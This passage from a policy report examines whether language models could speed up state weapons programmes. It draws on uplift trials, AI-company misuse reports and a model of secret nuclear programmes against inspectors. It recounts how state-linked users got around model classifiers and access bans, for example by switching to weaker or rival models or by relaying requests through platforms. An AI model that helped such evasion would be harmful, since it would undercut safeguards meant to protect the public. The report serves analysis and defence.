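The Soviet and Iraqi programmes resemble what Hymans found in nuclear programmes. But they are weaker evidence of a barrier than Libya's nuclear failure, because both states did end up with weapons. Poor organisation slowed the programmes and made their results worse, so a language model could still help.

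It is less clear what a model would have changed. The Soviet institutes had plenty of capable microbiologists, but they struggled mainly to learn what colleagues elsewhere had discovered. A model could not have supplied those findings unless managers had agreed to share them. In Iraq, a model might have been more useful as a source of general technical advice, though scientists who are afraid to report failures may not act on good advice.

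The counterargument is that models now contribute to research-level science, and that experts are best able to use such help. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their novices gained so little while other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. An expert knows what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and has the skill to act on it. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, too, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, and people who didn't tended to carry the errors into their plans.

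If experts do gain more, the small effect found in novices would be misleading. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 would take an amateur from 0.1% to only 0.14%, and a capable team from 40% to 56%. But the laboratory trial does not show that the 1.4 multiplier applies to experts. Their multiplier could be larger because they use models better, or close to 1 because they already know most of what a model would tell them.

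Some of Anthropic's testers thought the model helped most where they knew least, which seems to contradict the idea that experts gain more. One of them pointed out that this could be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. But both observations could be true, because a complete beginner can't use the answers and a leading specialist hardly needs them. The largest gain may go to trained scientists working just outside their specialty, which would explain why the generalist biologists did so well in the crop exercise.

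Weapons programmes in smaller or isolated countries probably have many such people. North Korea can order a good microbiologist or chemist to work on an unfamiliar problem, but it can't easily hire a foreign specialist to help. The crop exercise therefore seems more relevant to states than the trials with novices, even though it had only six two-person teams and a harmless subject. It suggests that a model could plausibly fill some gaps in a small team's expertise, but it doesn't show that the team could then make a weapon work. No published trial has compared experienced scientists with and without a model over months of laboratory work.

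Many states could already make the older kinds of chemical and biological weapon, so more knowledge would make the biggest difference to new kinds, but today's models are weakest at these. Anthropic's testers repeatedly found that the models produced few original ideas, proposed complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. A team of experts can correct some of these faults, but doing so takes time from the work the model was supposed to speed up.

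### What carries over to nuclear work

Nuclear programmes should have the same gap between a good plan and a working result, since they also need workshops, practice and people who recognise a mistake. So a model's high score on nuclear questions would not show that it could help a state build anything faster. The user's own training probably matters there too. If a generalist biologist can do much of a plant specialist's work with a model's help, a physicist or engineer might be able to cover for a missing colleague in a field with a large open literature, such as electronics.

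The fourfold gain in accuracy at the computer and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory can't be used to estimate how many months a model would save a nuclear programme. Biologists publish a great deal about how their experiments work, and models have learned from it, so a model's skill in virology is poor evidence of its skill in the secret later stages of nuclear weapons work.

Biological and nuclear work also differ in how people discover their mistakes. A biologist whose cells die can usually try again within days, and the novices in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts. A country that has never tested a nuclear device may not find an error until much later, and a full test would reveal the programme. A model that states guesses confidently could therefore set back a nuclear programme more than a biological one. But much nuclear work is calculation, which a trained user can check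 more easily than advice on handling living cells.

The laboratory trial measured what novices could do with materials they were given. The nuclear equivalent is a government that already has fissile material, as North Korea does. North Korea's scientists also have decades of experience that the novices lacked.

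## Have states been seen using language models for weapons work?

AI companies have caught people with apparent links to governments using their models to work on conventional weapons. They have also found scientists in state-backed programmes using models for biological research that could help someone make a weapon, but they haven't shown that any of those scientists meant to make one. None of the cases below involves designing a nuclear weapon.

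The evidence comes from AI companies' security teams, which look for accounts that break the rules, try to identify who runs them, and publish some of their findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most relevant report and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. As far as Anthropic knows, it contains the first evidence a private company has published that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons.

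### Biological research

Anthropic describes five cases of people using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". All five involved working scientists, and all the research had possible peaceful uses, such as drugs, vaccines or early warning of outbreaks. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

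Most of the five projects had some connection to a state. One had a state-sponsored grant and was to take place at a military research institute. Another belonged to a state-associated laboratory, and two more were part of state-supported research programmes. Most of the users were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Those places include China and Russia as well as Iran, so this is little help in identifying which governments were involved.

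The amount of help varied. In one case, Anthropic's classifiers kept a researcher from using its stronger models for the most sensitive work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models instead, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. That probably saved a scientist a lot of time, but the laboratory would still have had to run the experiments.

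Anthropic banned the accounts it found, with mixed results. It discovered the project at the military institute when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. Investigators then found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military connections. Anthropic closed the platform's accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and began using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

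The two state-supported programmes studied toxins, and Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds. A researcher in one of the programmes asked Claude to describe some substances vaguely in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, although scientists also have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished work from rivals.

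A scientist's intentions may not show whether the work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science. Such a researcher's conversations with a model could look as innocent as those of someone who really was doing basic science.

Some news coverage described the findings more strongly than Anthropic did. In the Reuters report *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote that Anthropic had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". But the published cases don't establish that anyone was developing a weapon.

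Anthropic concludes that state actors of concern are behind significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely get around its access controls. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Conventional weapons

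The evidence of intent is much clearer for conventional weapons, because some of the users were plainly working on them. Anthropic published six cases:

| Where | What the user was working on | Who Anthropic thinks it was |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A cell of engineers |
| China | Specifications and software for an anti-torpedo weapon | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
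| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | A small freelance team, not a state body |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | A defence researcher with links to military institutes |
| Russia | Buying goods with military and civilian uses | A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |
| China | Intelligence on foreign directed-energy weapons | A self-described editor of defence intelligence publications |

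Several of these attributions are tentative. Anthropic bases them on account data, conversations and users' claims about themselves, which may be false. The anti-torpedo user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry. The Russian drone team claimed to be funded by the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic couldn't confirm this.

The Yemeni case comes closest to showing what a model did for a weapons programme. The engineers were working on a guided rocket and two missile projects, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. They used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The Houthi movement, which Iran has armed,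 controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic identifies the engineers only by their location.

In the four cases that involved developing weapons, the users already had expertise and access to the hardware. They wanted software, which a model can supply. This fits the biology trials, in which models seemed to help trained people fill gaps in their skills.

The Russian procurement case may be just as relevant to a nuclear programme, since Iraq and Libya relied on foreign suppliers for theirs. The user used Claude to help find intermediaries and write enquiries that hid who would receive the goods. Anthropic found this kind of misuse particularly hard to spot because each request looked like ordinary office work.

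### Iranian and North Korean users

AI companies have found many users linked to Iran and North Korea, but these users mostly used the models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The units were using Claude to build tools for monitoring Iranians. The organisation behind one unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in one year.

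Another Iran-linked user came closer to weapons work, using Claude to gather public information about American naval forces in the region and compile it into targeting handbooks. Anthropic banned the account and alerted government authorities. The handbooks could help Iran aim its existing weapons but wouldn't help it develop new ones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes an Iranian government-backed group that used Google's Gemini model to research targets, invent believable reasons for contacting them, and develop malware. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to study defence and cybersecurity companies and their technical jobs. Google had not yet seen any government-backed hackers gain a breakthrough capability from AI.

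Later reports describe heavier use. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that its adversaries were moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that actors linked to North Korea were showing significant interest in using AI to find and exploit software flaws. By November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly using teams of autonomous agents.

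OpenAI's most recent Iranian case involved propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to support fake journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint account of state-linked hackers. An Iranian group had used OpenAI's models for help with phishing and code. A North Korean group had used them for espionage, looking for experts on defence and on North Korea's own nuclear programme and drafting text that was probably for phishing them.

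Language models may help North Korea's weapons programmes more through fraud and hacking than by answering questions about weapons. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that North Koreans were using models to get remote technology jobs under false identities. The US government says the wages from such schemes help pay for the country's weapons. Hackers might also use a model to write a convincing job offer, get into a defence company and steal designs that aren't in any model's training data.

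None of these reports from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft describes a state using a model to develop a nuclear weapon. Apart from the search for experts, the nearest case comes from an earlier Google study, reported by Fortune (2025), in which North Korean groups used Gemini to research South Korean nuclear power plants. That research could help a spy or a saboteur, but it has little to do with building a bomb. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, predicts that Iran will use AI where it can as it rebuilds its missile and drone forces.

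### How well models do on conventional weapons tasks

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested how well models could do two kinds of work that it had seen people misusing Claude for: finding people from what they post online, and writing software for drones.

The models were very good at working out where photographs were taken. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km on 6,000 photographs without location data. The best players of a geography guessing game typically miss by about 151 km, though on different photographs.

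For the drone tasks, each model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone, received the test-flight results, and revised its code. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit the target on 80% of launches at the easiest level, where the target was a parked, brightly coloured vehicle. Its hit rate across all nine levels, which included camouflaged and evasive vehicles, was 20%. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit the target on 15% of launches at the easiest level and 1.6% overall. Most models could drop a payload close to a stationary target, but none could complete the hardest navigation test, in which false GPS signals threw the drone off course.

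Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly measure how much the models help human engineers, and no engineers took part. It considers the results a minimum because the models had no internet access and nobody to correct their mistakes. That is reasonable, but the simulation was also simpler than a battlefield, and software that works in a simulation can still fail on a real drone.

The results suggest that a model can already do useful engineering when it can test its work and try again. North Korea's missile engineers could benefit because they fly missiles regularly. Its warhead designers would probably benefit less, because they have had no nuclear test to learn from since 2017. Anthropic also expects material shortages to remain a bottleneck in many cases.

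### What company reports can prove

A report that someone tried to use a model for weapons work is good evidence of interest, but it isn't evidence that the model made the work easier. The Yemeni engineers might have found the fault in their rocket just as quickly with a textbook, or Claude's explanation might have been wrong.

Companies also see only what happens on their own services. The Chinese researcher working on air defences ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the account didn't shut it down. If a state used only open-weight models, no developer would have a record of its work.

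Suppose ten government teams are using language models for weapons work, and seven of them run the models on their own computers. If AI companies catch one of the other three and decide not to publish the case, the public count will be zero.

The teams that get caught are probably not typical either. Anthropic observes that users who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones make their requests look harmless. A secret weapons programme could go further and give each scientist only a small part of the problem, as the Soviet Union did.

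Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases to publish, so they can't show how common this kind of misuse is. It withheld the countries and the scientific details of the biological cases, which protected people who may be innocent and kept dangerous information out of print, but also left outsiders unable to check its judgement. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, the Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun said that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position, because people expect them to make such judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

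Anthropic has some interest in how readers interpret the findings. In the report on its weapons tests, it argues for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips and for more caution about open-weight models, some of which compete with its own. But both reports also contain a good deal that embarrasses the company, including cases where its safeguards failed, so they don't read like simple advertising.

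The lack of a public nuclear case is therefore weak evidence that states aren't using models for nuclear work. It is still some evidence, because Iranian security agencies were careless enough to use an American company's model for surveillance, and people working on nuclear weapons might be careless too. But Iran's nuclear scientists have an unusually strong reason to avoid American services, since Israel has been killing them. And if a company did find one of them using its model, it might tell the US government and keep the case secret.

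### What would show that a model made a difference

Convincing evidence would connect a model's advice to something that then worked. Suppose the Yemeni group had been stuck on the same fault for a year, changed its software on Claude's advice, and then flew the rocket successfully. With the conversations, the group's engineering records and the results of both flights, an investigator could make a good case that Claude had saved the group time. The case would be stronger if similar groups without a model remained stuck.

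The company would have, at best, only part of that evidence for a state's nuclear programme. The rest would have to come from spies, defectors, inspectors or captured documents, such as the archive Israel took from Tehran in 2018. Investigators would need to know how far the programme had got before its scientists began using the model, which problems were holding it up, and whether it received more money or foreign help at about the same time.

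Faster progress would not by itself show that a language model had helped. If North Korea's warhead production doubled next year, a new enrichment plant would be a more likely explanation. It would be stronger evidence if a programme solved a problem it had been stuck on for years, or did with thirty people what had previously taken two hundred, and its staff credited a model in their own records.

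Such records could take a long time to appear. Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to giving the Soviet Union the design of the American bomb, but historians had to wait until the 1990s for Russian documents showing in detail how Soviet scientists used it.

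## Could AI tip the balance between secret nuclear programmes and the inspectors looking for them?

A government building a nuclear weapon in secret has to finish before anyone finds out. AI could help by letting it use a smaller team and simulate some experiments that outsiders might otherwise notice. But inspectors and intelligence agencies can also use AI to search satellite images, trade records and camera footage.

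Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a mathematical model of the competition between states hiding nuclear programmes and inspectors trying to find them. They offer it as a way to think through the problem, not as a prediction.

### How the model works

The model gives each side a score. P(t) is a would-be nuclear state's ability to evade detection, t years after 2025, and D(t) is everyone else's ability to detect it. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

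RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index is positive when the hiding state has the advantage and negative when the detectors do. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30.

P follows a logistic curve, which climbs steeply at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The ceiling is 120, since even a brilliant AI can't remove physical limits such as how fast a plant can process material. With these values the curve is

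P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where e is about 2.718 and g sets the speed of growth.

D rises in steps because governments have mostly improved detection after discovering something they had missed. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Khan network led to closer tracking of trade and shipping. In the baseline case, D gains 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven, reaching 59.

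A second formula turns the gap into a probability of detection:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

When the detectors lead by 30 points, they are almost certain to find a secret programme. Their chance is 98% with a 10-point lead, 55% when the two sides are level, and 12% when the detectors are 10 points behind. It never drops below 10%, because something can always give a programme away.

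The last input is λ, the number of secret attempts that states begin each year. The baseline value is 0.05, or one attempt every twenty years. Multiplying λ by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the results over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

R(10) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 10

In the baseline case, g is 0.23. P reaches 53 after six years, overtakes D after about 6.3 years, and reaches 80 by the tenth year, when D is 59. R(10) is 0.17, which means a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade.

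Nearly all of that risk builds up after P overtakes D, so counting only those years gives almost the same answer. Once P is well ahead, 90% of attempts go undetected, or 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. The decade has 3.7 years left at that point, which gives 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17 undetected attempts.

Allison and Herzog then change three things. They let AI speed up P. They give the detectors a "moonshot" programme, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years and a sharper response to each point of advantage. They also let states respond to the opportunity, so λ rises towards four times its normal value as P pulls far ahead. This rise represents two or three of the governments that now build up civilian nuclear technology without seeking a weapon deciding that they could get away with seeking one.

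| Growth of P | P overtakes D after | R(10) | With better detection | If states respond | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (g = 0.23) | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Faster (g = 0.33) | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Very fast (g = 1.19) | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when AI improves slowly and halves it in the middle case. In the fastest case it makes little difference, delaying the moment P overtakes D by only about four months. If states also respond to the opportunity, the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 1.44, which means a 76% chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that under very fast AI progress, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a weapon.

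### What the results depend on

Allison and Herzog chose the scores of 20 and 50 to reflect a general view that detectors are ahead today. Nobody has measured either quantity, and it isn't clear what one point would represent.

The ceiling on P matters more than the starting scores. P can rise to 120, while D stops at 59 without the moonshot and 82 with it, so P always overtakes D eventually and faster AI only brings the date forward. With a ceiling of 40, P would never catch up and the risk would stay close to zero however fast AI improved. The paper's checks vary the ceiling only between 100 and 140. The right ceiling depends on how much of a weapons programme AI can hide, and producing fissile material leaves physical traces that better advice can't remove.

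The 98% reduction in risk makes the moonshot look more effective than it is, because it covers only ten years. In the slow case, P is only two points behind D when the decade ends, and it would overtake D about four months later unless the detectors improved again. The moonshot therefore gains about four years, which is still valuable.

The growth rates are borrowed from other technologies. The slow rate matches the spread of 3D printing, the middle one reflects Moore's law and the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and the fastest reflects an estimate that some AI capabilities double every seven months. None of these measures a state's ability to hide a nuclear programme. For example, doubling the length of the programs an AI can write doesn't halve the heat an enrichment plant gives off. The slow case also assumes that language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate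 student, which already looks out of date.

The paper supports its figure of 0.05 attempts a year with two estimates. The first assumes that about ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. The second takes the four secret programmes found since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and removes the two that began before 1991, which leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. But a count of two is statistically compatible with a true rate from under 0.01 to about 0.2 a year. The list also omits Libya, and it can't include any programme that nobody found.

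The largest result in the table, 1.44, comes more from the political assumption that more states would try than from AI making programmes easier to hide. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the figures behind that assumption are "based on plausibility rather than precedent". If attempts stayed at 0.05 a year, with at least a 10% chance of detection, R(10) couldn't exceed 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, even if AI made hiding as easy as the model allows from the first day. That is only slightly above the 0.40 in the table.

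That assumption is broadly reasonable, since people take more risks when they expect to get away with them. But a government would first have to know that it was ahead, and it can't see what foreign intelligence agencies know. Libya kept buying from the Khan network for three years after American and British agencies had penetrated it. Leaders might fail to notice a real advantage, or get caught because they wrongly believed they had one.

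The paper's model is probably too optimistic about the present. The paper bases the steepness of its detection curve on an IAEA target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, but its formula makes detection almost certain in 2025. If the true figure is a steady 90%, the world should expect 0.05 undetected attempts a decade without any help from AI. One of the paper's checks also wrongly claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. By the paper's own formula, the risk would fall by about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection would drop only from 90% to 85%.

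The model also ignores how long the work takes, and counts each attempt as found or missed according to the balance when it starts. By Hymans's count, successful programmes that began after about 1970 took roughly seventeen years, so an attempt still undetected in its eighth year could be found later or fail to produce a bomb.

The model's conclusion about timing depends less on the exact numbers. If AI quickly makes states better at hiding nuclear programmes, improvements in detection will do very little once those states are ahead of inspectors, so governments should fund them before the next scandal.

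The model fits neither Iran nor North Korea very well. North Korea no longer hides that it has nuclear weapons. Iran may already have enough material for several, in a place inspectors can't go, so the signs that detectors normally rely on could be missing. Turning the material into a weapon is much harder to detect than producing it, because the work can be done in small laboratories.

### Whether states could use what AI offers

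The model assumes that a state benefits from AI as soon as AI improves. Montgomery doubts this, and separates the spread of a technology into four stages:

- Diffusion, when new users get access to it.
- Adoption, when they put it into regular use.
- Integration, when they change their existing work to fit it.
- Stabilisation, when other countries respond and limit the effect.

A state can get stuck at any stage of acquiring nuclear technology. Adoption requires practical skill and a reasonable industrial base. Integration requires competent management, and a programme built around one way of producing fissile material may struggle to switch to another. Governments transferred sensitive nuclear technology, such as enrichment plants, at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. An open-weight model makes diffusion easier, but a state must still get through the later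 stages.

Allison and Herzog reply that this history concerns hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already in everyday use, so a government will have people skilled in using it before starting a weapons programme. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. They also expect AI to pass on some of the tacit knowledge whose absence held earlier programmes back.

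The reply is convincing about adoption, because a nuclear engineer who already uses a language model every day needs no special training to ask it about a pump. It is less convincing about integration. Ukraine's hobbyists had spent years flying real drones, and someone who has only discussed centrifuges with a chatbot would lack that kind of practical experience. Familiarity with AI also would not fix the bad management that Hymans describes.

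The sharpest disagreement is over whether other countries' responses would stabilise the balance. Montgomery expects them to respond to new dangers as they did after Iraq and the Khan network, keeping the balance roughly where it was. Allison and Herzog cite the same two cases as evidence that detection improves only after a failure. Both readings are fair, and the choice between them depends on how quickly a state can complete a nuclear programme. When centrifuge technology spread over decades, governments had time to learn from Iraq's example before the next country succeeded. They might not have that time if AI let a state finish in five years.

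### How detectors use AI

Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and some carry sensors that can detect heat from a reactor or an enrichment plant. AI can search more of these images than human analysts can. Allison and Herzog report that researchers have had early success combining AI with heat images, but finding nuclear sites automatically remains difficult because states disguise them.

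Heat from centrifuges can help inspectors find secret enrichment sites. Montgomery points out that a building full of centrifuges made with 3D printers gives off as much heat as a building full of ordinary ones. Heat probably helped reveal Kangson, a secret North Korean enrichment site. But a government can also use better satellites to learn which buildings attract attention, and it can use AI to produce fake images and documents to mislead analysts.

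Secret plants are hard to find mostly because they are so rare. Suppose an AI system examines 100,000 industrial buildings, two of which are secret enrichment plants. It flags both, but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, leaving analysts about 1,000 legitimate buildings to rule out. If a check of trade records also wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate buildings, and its errors were unrelated to the AI system's, both checks would flag only about ten of them. In practice the errors overlap, because a legitimate factory may look like an enrichment plant and buy similar equipment.

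Intelligence agencies already use software to look for suspicious patterns in trade, financial and shipping data, but it is hard to know what a purchase means. Montgomery contrasts two orders for metal tubes. North Korea's order was a sign of uranium enrichment, while the tubes Iraq ordered were for rockets, although the American government cited them as evidence of a nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. An AI trained on past cases would have very few confirmed ones to learn from. In one American trial, machine learning applied to news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks.

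AI has done better with narrower tasks. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, by combining data on ground tremors, sound waves and traces of radioactive material. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed a tool that reviews footage from cameras in nuclear plants, which inspectors otherwise watch for thousands of hours. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. European inspectors helped to train the tool and are now introducing it across the EU.

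The Joint Research Centre maintains that the tool still catches everything that matters. That is the developer's own judgement, and it is difficult to test because there are hardly any real diversions of nuclear material to train or test the tool on. The tool also reviews footage only from sites that inspectors already know about, so it can't find a secret plant by itself, though it could give inspectors more time for other work.

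The IAEA faces the same limits on a larger scale. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about eight images a day for the whole world, so software that can search millions of images won't help much unless the agency gets far more of them.

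The IAEA is cautious about AI, with good reason. Language models sometimes invent plausible answers, and a false accusation could help start a war. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the agency's report on a January 2025 workshop, describes AI as already useful for sorting public information and reviewing footage, but rules out letting it replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a country has kept its promises. The report also warns that states might use AI in producing nuclear material, including in enrichment.

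Money and politics also slow inspectors' adoption of AI. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools for analysing data among the things the agency needs from its supporters. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticises the treaty's members for sidelining uses such as AI-assisted monitoring at their 2025 preparatory meeting. Interest had grown by November 2026, when about 1,000 people attended the IAEA's symposium on inspections. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* included sessions on using AI, supervising it, and setting rules for technologies, such as AI, that could undermine inspections.

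Allison and Herzog want governments, inspectors and technology companies to set up a joint programme to speed this up. It would offer prizes for inspection tools, develop new sensors and regularly test how a state might use new technology to evade detection. That seems sensible, because AI companies spend far more on making their models better at science than anyone spends on nuclear inspections, and a weapons programme can use those models.

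None of this gives inspectors the right to enter a building. Satellite images may show trucks outside a tunnel, as they did at Isfahan, but inspectors still have to go inside to find out what the trucks were carrying.

### Reducing the wish for a bomb

In the model, halving the number of attempts halves R(10) in every scenario, including the fastest one, where better detection hardly helps. This follows automatically from the definition of R(10), which is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that escape. The underlying point is still sound, because having an excellent AI model doesn't make a government more dangerous if that government doesn't want a nuclear weapon.

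Several countries have stopped for roughly that reason. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and Brazil and Argentina among those that made a more serious but limited attempt. A lack of clear motive seems to have been important in each case, although motives are hard to study because leaders rarely write down their real reasons. Most of these countries had the industry and scientists to continue. This supports Kemp's view that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

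Allison and Herzog suggest promises of protection tailored to particular countries and international arrangements to supply nuclear fuel. A country that fears attack has less need of a bomb if a powerful ally will defend it, and a country that can reliably buy reactor fuel has less excuse to enrich uranium. In the 1970s, the United States used its influence as a protector to press South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work.

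Iran and North Korea are much harder cases, because they would have to trust the promises of the country they fear most. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea's government has cited that as a reason to keep its weapons. Iran had no bomb and was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and the United States attacked it. An offer to either government would therefore have to include something that the other side couldn't easily take back.

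António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September that the forces driving the spread of nuclear weapons were growing stronger while the guardrails against it were falling, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment sees renewed interest in the bomb in several regions.

AI could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons even if nobody cheats. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a nuclear weapon. If AI makes secret programmes harder to find, a clean inspection report on Iran becomes less reassuring, and Saudi leaders have more reason to prepare for the worst. Good inspections therefore make states less likely to want weapons, as well as less able to hide them. In April 2026, Rafael Grossi insisted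 that any agreement between the United States and Iran include "very detailed" measures to verify Iran's nuclear activities (Newsday, 2026).

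## How well have secrecy laws kept weapons knowledge from spreading?

Since 1946 the United States has relied on an unusually strict secrecy law to keep nuclear weapons knowledge from spreading. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers a language model's output.

### Physicists who censored themselves

Scientists tried nuclear secrecy before any government did. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and that Germany might use one to build a bomb. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist, on 2 February. He proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the question privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible.

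Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing nuclear research, but Joliot-Curie refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official US government history of the bomb project, suggests he refused because an American journal had printed a letter on the subject, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists went on publishing for about another year, and American self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940.

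*New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. It also concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme, though this may not have mattered because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

The best evidence that secrecy caused a delay concerns a single measurement. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, recount that American physicists withheld a finding that a common material would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured the same property incorrectly and switched to a scarcer material that they could never get enough of. They might have found their mistake if the Americans had published.

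Secrecy can also draw attention to the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### The born secret rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created Restricted Data, a legal category for all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that officials had chosen to release. A new Act in 1954 added weapon design to the definition.

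Most classified government information becomes secret when an official decides it should be. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that probably about three people drafted and proofread the clause defining Restricted Data.

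The rule covers private inventions too. In 2001 the Department of Energy (2001), which had taken over the commission's weapons work, classified parts of a uranium enrichment process that an Australian company had developed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the government had not classified privately held information for more than twenty years. A former head of classification later told the federation about an earlier case involving a private company's laser fusion research in the 1970s.

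### The Soviet bomb and Atoms for Peace

The United States published much about the bomb before it had a secrecy law. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the most useful fact, that a bomb could work. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the army released Smyth's history of the bomb project. It described the science and the industrial effort in general terms and left out how the bombs worked. Officials wanted the public to know enough to debate the subject, and wanted former staff to know what they could safely discuss. The Soviet government had the book translated and printed.

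The 1946 Act also came too late to stop Klaus Fuchs, who had described the bomb to the Soviet Union the year before. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. The American monopoly lasted only three years under the Act. The Act did keep information from Britain, which had helped build the first bombs and had to develop its own alone until its first test in 1952.

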